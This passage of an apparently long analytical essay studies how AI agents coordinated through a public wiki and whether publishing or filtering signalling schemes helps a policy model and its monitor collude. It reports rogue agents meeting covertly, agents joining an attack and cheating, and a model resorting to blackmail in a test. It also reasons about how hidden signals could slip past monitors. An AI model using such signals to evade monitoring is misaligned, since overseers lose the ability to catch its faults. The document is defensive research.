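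This was enough to gather many agents on a few pages, because each new edit put its page back at the top of the list. In a simulation the researchers ran, each newcomer opened a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked at random from the last 100 edits. About 2.8% of the simulated pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% of the real ones.

Usernames followed a similar pattern. Agents built them from capitalised pieces such as Research, Helper and Scout. The 1,201 names contained more than 4,000 pieces, but only 256 different ones, and the popular pieces changed from day to day. Watcher was common on 17 June and Scout on 20 June. If Scout appeared in two of the last ten names, about two in ten newcomers used it too.

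For wording, the researchers examined 17 cases in which agents used two competing forms for the same purpose, such as "deadline" and "horizon". They modelled the probability that an agent writes form A as:

*P*(A) = *μ*_A + (1 − *μ*_A − *μ*_B)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is form A's share of the examples in view, and *μ*_A and *μ*_B are the probabilities that the agent writes A or B from habit, regardless of the examples. The sum *μ*_A + *μ*_B is how often the agent follows habit instead of copying the examples. It averaged 0.09 for terms that the agents coined on the wiki, 0.23 for near-synonyms and 0.28 for matters of style such as capital letters.

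The formula also implies how often two agents would match. Suppose the habit terms are equal for both forms. Two agents that read the same page, which uses only one form, will match about 91% of the time on a coined term and 76% of the time on a matter of style. If they instead read two pages that use opposite forms, they will match only 9% of the time on the coined term and 24% on the matter of style. Copying therefore helps agents match when they read the same page, but when they read different pages it can make them match less often than the 50% expected if they chose at random.

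On the real pages, two uses of a convention agreed about 19 percentage points more often when they were on the same page than when they were on different pages. If every agent had learned the convention from published text, they should have used the same form on every page. Published text is therefore unlikely to explain most of these choices, although it may have shaped the agents' underlying habits.

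The evidence for copying is strong but indirect, because nobody recorded what each agent read. Agents on the same page also tended to have the same task, so some may have used the same words for that reason. Shared tasks are a weaker explanation for changes in wording under a single username. When a username had used one near-synonym and the page used another, its next message matched the page 77% of the time. For coined terms and style, the next message matched the page only about half the time.

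*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which language-model agents searched a map for a high payoff and could see other agents' guesses. The agents tended to agree independently on the centre as a starting point, and then copied more than human participants did. How much an agent copied was only weakly correlated with how much it earned (0.25, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for two conventional search methods). An agent may therefore follow a visible convention even when it gets little benefit from it.

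De Marzo and colleagues warn that anyone who can write on such a page can plant a convention, without access to the models or their prompts. Coined terms would be the easiest to plant. Nobody would have to publish a signalling scheme in time for the models' training, because the models could read it on the page. But this would help a policy only if its monitor read the same page.

### Why that wiki?

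Copying explains what agents did on the wiki, but the analysis begins when they arrive. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, went through the researchers' report on the day it appeared and called the agents' choice of this particular wiki an open question. The three obvious explanations predict different things, and so does a fourth that Willison suggests:

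| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Each agent independently picks the same obvious place | Many agents go to one site before anyone has left a message there |
| Agents follow traces that others have left | Early agents try many sites, and later ones gather where they find messages |
| Agents learned a convention from published text | Separate groups use the same site or format from the start, but models that have not read the text do not |
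| Training rewarded earlier agents for using the wiki | Later agents go straight to it, even if all the messages have gone |

noze's post argues for the first explanation, treating the wiki as a focal point for models that had learned from the same text. There is some support for this. While looking for traces of AI agents online, Von Arx and her colleagues asked Kimi K3, another developer's model, which old forums and wikis might accept posts from an environment with restrictions like the agents'. The software behind these wikis came second on its list of wikis. Two developers' models may therefore have the same idea of what kind of site would work. It also helped the researchers find the agents, much as the seekers in the hide-and-seek experiments thought of the same box as the hiders.

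But Kimi named a type of software that many sites use, and DSEWiki, with 20 edits in ten years, is hardly an obvious choice among them. Fortune (2026) reported that agents also tried a dozen other sites, including a chemistry teacher's wiki with close to 30 edits and text-sharing sites with more than 100 messages. If every agent had found DSEWiki obvious, they would have had little reason to try the others.

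Wikipedia did not become a meeting place, though it would be a much more obvious choice of wiki. Wikimedia Foundation's *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) describes mostly test edits on the foundation's wikis, along with notes that some agents wrote about their tasks on a public note-taking tool. The foundation found no evidence that these notes led to coordination. Perhaps its sites were harder to use from inside the agents' restricted environment. Whatever the reason, a site's fame did not determine where the agents met, and leaving a note did not guarantee that other agents would respond to it.

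The agents tried many sites early on and then used one heavily, which fits the second explanation best. Of the 14,591 edits that De Marzo and colleagues counted in the release, 13,372 were on the largest of its four wikis. But traces on a site can't attract an agent that has never opened it, unless a link or a search leads there. The jump on 16 June is also ambiguous, since OpenAI may have started more agents that day. It seems most likely that the agents' general knowledge narrowed the search to a few kinds of site, and that earlier messages then determined which site they used.

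Willison suggests instead that agents used the wiki during training, and that the rewards built knowledge of it into later versions of the model. Newly started agents would then already know where to go. According to noze, the researchers don't know whether the questions were part of training or testing. If they were only a test, the model would not have learned from the results. OpenAI could probably settle this by checking whether agents mentioned the wiki in their reasoning before they had seen any sign of it, but the outside researchers had only the posts.

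None of these accounts links a published signalling scheme to either incident. The agents also could not have learned from the newspapers that DSEWiki was a meeting place, because the story appeared more than two months after they had left. Later models may learn it that way.

Published text did give the agents in the July test a different kind of common ground. Many instances had read the research paper that describes the test and concluded from it that a grader would check how they had reached their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not included such a check. The agents also discussed this expectation on the board, so it is hard to say how many would have reached it on their own.

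### What a policy and its monitor would lack

An agent could leave notes in several places, and it lost very little if nobody answered one. A failed signal is riskier for a policy that marks a flaw for a monitor, because if the monitor doesn't recognise the signal, it may report the flaw.

The agents could also explain what they meant. An agent that didn't understand an abbreviation could read the rest of the page, and agents that used different words could still understand each other. A hidden signal has to be understood without any explanation in the text, so a monitor could not learn what the policy's words meant by copying them.

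Agents may have been unusually willing to join. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the July board during the attack quickly took part, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In DeepMind's swarm, by contrast, more of the agents that knew about the cheating objected to it than took part. Neither rate is a good estimate for policies and monitors, because the two have different jobs and monitors are instructed to report what they find.

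All the agents in both incidents apparently came from OpenAI. The July board brought together agents running on at least two OpenAI models, so they did not need identical weights to find one another, but those models probably shared much of their training. A useful comparison would be to run another company's agents in a copy of the same environment with every earlier message removed. If they also chose DSEWiki, the likely reason would be shared text or the restrictions. If they chose different places, OpenAI's training or the messages already on the wiki would become more likely explanations.

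## Would keeping such schemes out of print or out of training data help?

The agents in the 2026 incidents found one another without a published scheme, but later models will be able to read about how they did it. Kyle O’Brien, who led the experiments with the "quarantine" token, points out that future models will learn from detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack unless developers filter them out. He thinks it is unclear how much those reports would help a misaligned model. Human readers also needed the details. Site owners, for example, could use the account of the wiki messages to check their own sites for similar activity.

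Authors decide what to publish, while developers decide what their models train on and what a running model can look up. People often confuse these decisions. O'Brien says that *Alignment Pretraining* drew mocking replies on Twitter, although it contained no call for self-censorship.

| Who decides | Choice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Delay publication | Later models will still read the text |
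| Author | Leave out the working scheme | Other researchers can't easily check the result |
| Author | Share the scheme privately | Many researchers and some developers never see it |
| Author | Mark the text for exclusion from training | Developers may ignore the mark, and summaries may omit it |
| Developer | Filter the training data | The filter misses some relevant text and removes some harmless text |
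| Developer | Add documents about well-behaved AIs | The models still know the scheme |
| Developer | Limit what running models can look up | Agents become less useful |

### What authors can do

Leaving out the working scheme probably has the fewest drawbacks. Researchers can report how often two models matched, and under what conditions, without giving the rule the models used. Readers still learn how serious the risk is, but models get no rule to settle on. The researchers can send the details to others who want to repeat the experiment. This works less well if the published outline leaves only one obvious way to fill in the rest. Copies of one model often give the same answer to an open question, so an outline might be enough for them to coordinate even if it would not be for unrelated models.

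Delaying publication helps mainly if developers use the time to prepare. If an author sends them the scheme six months before publishing it, they can add a check for it before any model learns it from the paper. Without that check, the delay only moves the problem to a later generation of models.

Private sharing can keep a scheme out of training data for much longer, but the author has to choose who receives it. A developer who isn't told about the scheme can't screen for it. Researchers outside the large companies can't study it either, and a small private group may miss mistakes that a public discussion would catch. A forum could instead show such posts only to logged-in users. People could still read them, but most crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training data, could not. The restriction would stop working once somebody quoted a post on an open page.

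Some authors add a canary string, a unique run of characters that lets developers find a document and drop it from their training data. This works only if authors know about the string and developers search for it. Discussion of the paper elsewhere is harder to filter out. If a marked paper led to 40 summaries and replies, and only 10 repeated the string, developers who removed every marked page would still train on 30 accounts of the scheme.

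Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public copy of a large part of the web. *Is there a safe version of the common crawl?*, a question posted on LessWrong, asks for a version with dangerous material removed or at least labelled, especially text about misalignment and alignment strategies. It suggests that one group sort the text for everyone. Labels would be better than removal because each developer could see what was at stake and decide what to leave out. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use alignment methods, warns that altering public data can change other developers' models without their knowledge.

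### The case for restraint, and the replies

One argument for restraint is that a misaligned model could deceive its overseers only if it understood that it was in training, what they reward and how they check its behaviour. It could work out some of this from ordinary text, but probably not the details. The documents that explain the details are a tiny part of the training data, so removing them should have little downside.

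In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026), lead author of *Alignment Pretraining*, proposes more narrowly that developers should plausibly filter training data to remove information about their specific training environments, evaluations and oversight. Cam cites reports that some models already reason about their training: GLM-5.3 spontaneously considered how its actions in training might shape its later behaviour, and Claude Mythos 5.2 reasoned in detail about how a training method reinforces behaviour. Cam is confident that filtering would be somewhat useful, but says this confidence rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments, and that experiments are under way.

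The argument for withholding information fits details of oversight better than signalling schemes, because a model can invent a signal but not the facts about how a particular company tests its models. If a developer withholds one scheme, two colluders can still use any other that both happen to choose, though they lose a reason to expect each other to choose the same one.

A second argument is that predictions of AI misbehaviour may be self-fulfilling, because models learn from them how AIs behave. Many people who take this seriously still want developers to change the training data rather than authors to stop writing. A few authors holding back would make little difference to training data of trillions of words, and developers can't guard against a danger that nobody describes. But if the effect is strong and developers do nothing about it, publishing does some harm even when the author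 has good reasons.

Another argument against withholding text about misaligned AI is that nobody needs to withhold it if it does no harm, and developers need to know about the danger if models would misbehave after reading ordinary human writing anyway. Silence is the better policy only if models would behave well without text about misalignment and misbehave because of it. Even then it comes too late, because stories about rogue computers are decades old. The argument is weaker for a new signalling scheme, since its author can still decide not to publish it.

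A reasonable compromise is to discuss most risks openly and share one privately only if it is new, hard to think of or exceptionally severe. For signalling schemes, the most important of these criteria is how hard the scheme is to think of. Publishing a scheme so obvious that two models would settle on it unaided gives them little new information and alerts their developers, but publishing one that nobody would think of without reading about it could create a focal point that did not exist before.

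Computer security offers a case for openness. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and that only the key is secret, because a secret design rarely stays secret. Publishing a design also lets more people find its faults. By the same reasoning, developers should prefer oversight that still works when the models have read about it. The comparison is limited because software makers can often repair a published flaw with one fix that protects every customer who installs it, and developers can't do this for a signalling scheme. Each developer has to keep screening for the scheme and catch nearly every use.

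Leaks also do less damage here than in software security. An attacker who learns of a secret flaw can exploit it alone, but a model that learns a secret scheme needs a partner that knows it too. Suppose two unrelated models each have a 90% chance of learning a scheme if it is openly published, and a 30% chance if it is kept out of print or training data. If the chances are independent, withholding the scheme cuts the probability that both know it from 81% to 9%. For two copies of one model, the probability falls only from 90% to 30%, because either both know the scheme or neither does. Imperfect secrecy therefore works best against pairs of different models, which are also the pairs that published text most helps to coordinate.

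For the same reason, a developer doesn't always need other companies to cooperate. If the policy and the monitor come from different companies, either company can prevent the match by keeping the scheme out of its own model's training data. A company that uses one model in both roles only has to filter that model's data.

### What filtering has achieved so far

Developers would find it easier to keep a subject out of a model than to remove it later. Anthropic notes that methods for making a trained model forget something often remove it only partly or damage the model's other abilities. The company instead used a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find potentially harmful information in its training data, and then trained new models without that text. These models knew less about the harmful subjects, and the company found no other loss of ability.

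O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether models stay ignorant of material filtered out of their training data. They removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this retraining much better than models with ordinary safeguards.

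According to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same study, the researchers used about 1,200 multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that someone would need before working on a biological threat. That knowledge is not dangerous in itself, but they treated it as a stand-in for knowledge that is. They also drew on about 20,000 scientific papers that contained such knowledge and about 60,000 general biology papers. Even so, the filter removed a lot of harmless text along with the text it targeted.

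A more precise filter could reduce that loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents, and that filtering became more effective as models grew. Token-level filtering could be useful for signalling schemes, which may take up only a paragraph of an otherwise harmless article.

In other experiments, the missing knowledge was cheap to restore. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models, which had 8 million to 3 billion parameters, became worse at tasks involving viral proteins but mostly kept their performance on others. This difference was greater in larger models. Further training on the missing sequences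 restored the lost performance, at a computing cost of only about $80 for the largest models.

These models learned from protein sequences, so the result may not apply to language models. It also matters less for collusion than for misuse. A person who wants help with a dangerous virus has a reason to retrain a public model, but a developer has no reason to teach its own monitor a signalling scheme. The developer is more likely to do so by accident, by updating the monitor with newer web pages or with text written by a model that has learned the scheme.

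In the filtering study whose subject is closest to published signalling schemes, researchers at Geodesic Research and Redwood Research trained models from scratch with and without text relevant to subverting oversight. The filtered models knew much less about that subject but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. This makes it more plausible that a developer could remove signalling schemes from training data without making its models ignorant of AI. But a model that knows less about subversion might still choose the same signal as its copy, for example because their shared weights give them the same habit.

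### Why a short convention is harder to remove

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes the aim of filtering as deep ignorance, where a model lacks so much of the relevant knowledge that it is unlikely to be much help even to someone who has got past all its safeguards. In a difficult technical subject, this still holds if the filter misses a few documents, because each covers only a small part of what a person would need. But a signalling convention may take only a paragraph to explain, so a single missed document could contain all of it.

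Suppose 300 documents in a collection of one billion describe a scheme. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would remove 285 and leave 15. It would also remove about a million harmless documents, roughly 3,500 for each relevant one removed. Most of the harmless documents would probably concern related subjects such as codes, game theory and AI safety, so the model could end up noticeably worse at those, even though the filter removed only a thousandth of the collection.

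Nobody knows whether 15 documents would be enough. In the experiments with the "quarantine" token, ten million tokens of documents had little effect on behaviour, which suggests that 15 documents would have almost none. But a model may be able to recall a rule that it doesn't routinely follow. Anthropic found in testing that an early version of a Claude 4 model sometimes mentioned a fictional company from Anthropic's published experiments on misaligned AI. Details from one research project can therefore reach a later model, although a project may put far more text online than a single paper does.

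Filters also have trouble with text that doesn't mention what they are meant to remove. Engels and Nanda studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned some odd traits in supervised fine-tuning (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026). For example, it got confused about dates and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The traits came largely from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed a trait, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the remaining data carried the trait.

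Their work was about fine-tuning, and pretraining filters may do better. But their results suggest that a developer could delete every description of a scheme and still pass on a habit of using it, by training on answers from a model that has the habit. As with subliminal learning, the developer would have to check where the text came from as well as what it contained.

### Adding better examples

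Some developers may prefer to add text instead of removing it. Tice and colleagues got better results from adding documents about well-behaved AIs than from removing discussion of AI. O'Brien says this is why they did not make filtering a central recommendation. He thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but may not be the most pressing risk, because fairly simple changes late in pretraining already help a lot with today's models.

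Adding training documents about AIs behaving well might make a model less willing to collude. It would not remove what the model had learned about a scheme, so any two instances that were still willing to collude could still use the scheme as a focal point. The documents could even strengthen the focal point if they named the scheme to say that good AIs never use it. Documents about reporting problems honestly to a supervisor would avoid this risk because they wouldn't need to mention any signal.

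### Models that can look things up

Filtering controls what a model learns in training, but many agents can also search the web or read files. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the filtered information when somebody put it in their context, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a search tool would have the same effect. An agent could therefore read about a signalling convention at run time even if its developer had removed every mention from the training data.

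Looking up a convention is still harder than remembering it. An agent that has to search for a scheme needs a reason to search and leaves a record, while one that knows the scheme from training can use it without doing anything visible beforehand. The searching agent's partner also has to find the same scheme and expect the agent to have found it. Developers can make this kind of coordination less likely by blocking certain pages and checking what agents look up.

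Developers may not have to restrict web access for both instances. A policy that writes software often needs to read documentation online, but a monitor that reviews the code may need only the code and its instructions. Without web access, the monitor couldn't look up a scheme the policy had found. The policy could still explain the scheme somewhere the monitor would read it, but other reviewers could read the explanation too.

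The same finding is useful to developers. If a filtered model can use information in its context, developers can describe a known scheme to a trusted monitor when it needs to look for one. The monitor doesn't need to have learned the scheme in training, and the policy never has to be exposed to it.

### What developers would give up

Developers want AI models to help with safety research, and a model that has never read about collusion would be a poor assistant for studying it. Discussing their paper *Alignment Pretraining* online, Tice and colleagues said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI, because they thought it would make models much worse at reasoning about the subject. This could hold back automated safety research and leave policymakers and the public with worse advice about AI risk.

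A developer could train a model without the sensitive text, test whether it is safe, and only then teach a copy what a research assistant needs to know. The developer would have to trust its tests, since a research assistant might be the model it would least want to be misled by. For some tasks, it may be enough to put the material in the model's prompt. For example, GPT-6 Astra wrote the first draft of Cam's post about what models should not know from documents and an outline that Cam supplied.

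Another answer is to store the knowledge where developers can remove it. AE Studio (2026), which worked on this method with Anthropic, says a model can keep categories of knowledge such as advanced virology in separate modules, which its developer removes before release. In the company's tests, one model trained this way performed as well as several models trained separately from scratch. The source is a press release, and its categories are much broader than a handful of signalling schemes. But if the method worked for narrow subjects, a company could give its safety researchers the complete model and run the policy without the module.

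Ignorance might also make a model behave worse. In the same online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a commenter suggested that a model with no background knowledge of reward hacking could end up more misaligned. A model trained on text about reward hacking can recognise it as a known fault in training, while one without that background may learn some broader lesson from being rewarded for it. Similarly, a monitor trained without any text about hidden signals may fail to report one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

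*Position* raises the political objection that a tool for removing dangerous knowledge can remove any knowledge. Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to keep politically unwelcome text out of their training data. Filtering out a few signalling schemes is very different from political censorship, but developers would use the same methods, and outsiders can't easily tell what a company has removed. Companies could reduce this concern by publishing the categories they filter, but publishing the full list of schemes would give future models the same information again.

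### What one more paper adds

Print already describes many codes, so a new scheme would give colluders one more option. That could help them or get in their way. Suppose two models match at a rate *c*, and a new paper then attracts a share *s* of each model's choices, taken evenly from everything they chose before. Their new match rate is:

*s*² + (1 − *s*)²*c*

The paper raises the match rate only if *s* is greater than 2*c* / (1 + *c*). The table applies this condition to the invented examples used earlier.

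| Situation before the paper | Match rate | Share the new scheme must attract to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signals, none more popular than another | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 50 equally well-known schemes | 2% | 3.9% |
| One well-known convention | 4% | 7.7% |
| Copies with a strong shared quirk | 36% | 52.9% |

If 50 equally well-known schemes are already in print and a new one becomes equally popular, it attracts about 2% of choices and makes matching slightly harder. If one convention is already well known, a new scheme that attracts 5% of choices lowers the match rate from 4% to about 3.9%, while one that attracts 20% raises it to about 6.6%. Copies with a strong quirk would do better to ignore the paper unless its scheme attracted more than half of their choices.

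The formula applies only if both models have read the paper. If only one has, because the other finished training earlier, the model that has read it will sometimes choose the new scheme, and those choices will never produce a match. If it does so 20% of the time, a 4% match rate would fall to 3.2%.

Publishing one more obscure scheme when many are already in print is therefore unlikely to help colluders and may hinder them a little. The first paper to set out a scheme for a policy and its monitor is more worrying. Most known codes were invented for people who could agree on them beforehand, so this scheme would stand out like the single house on Schelling's map.

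Later authors could then make that scheme more prominent by using it as their standard example. Shared examples make results easier to compare, but every survey, benchmark and news story that repeats the same working scheme gives models another reason to expect each other to know it. Authors can avoid this by describing the scheme in general terms and citing the original, or by inventing a harmless convention like the tiles in the proposed experiment.
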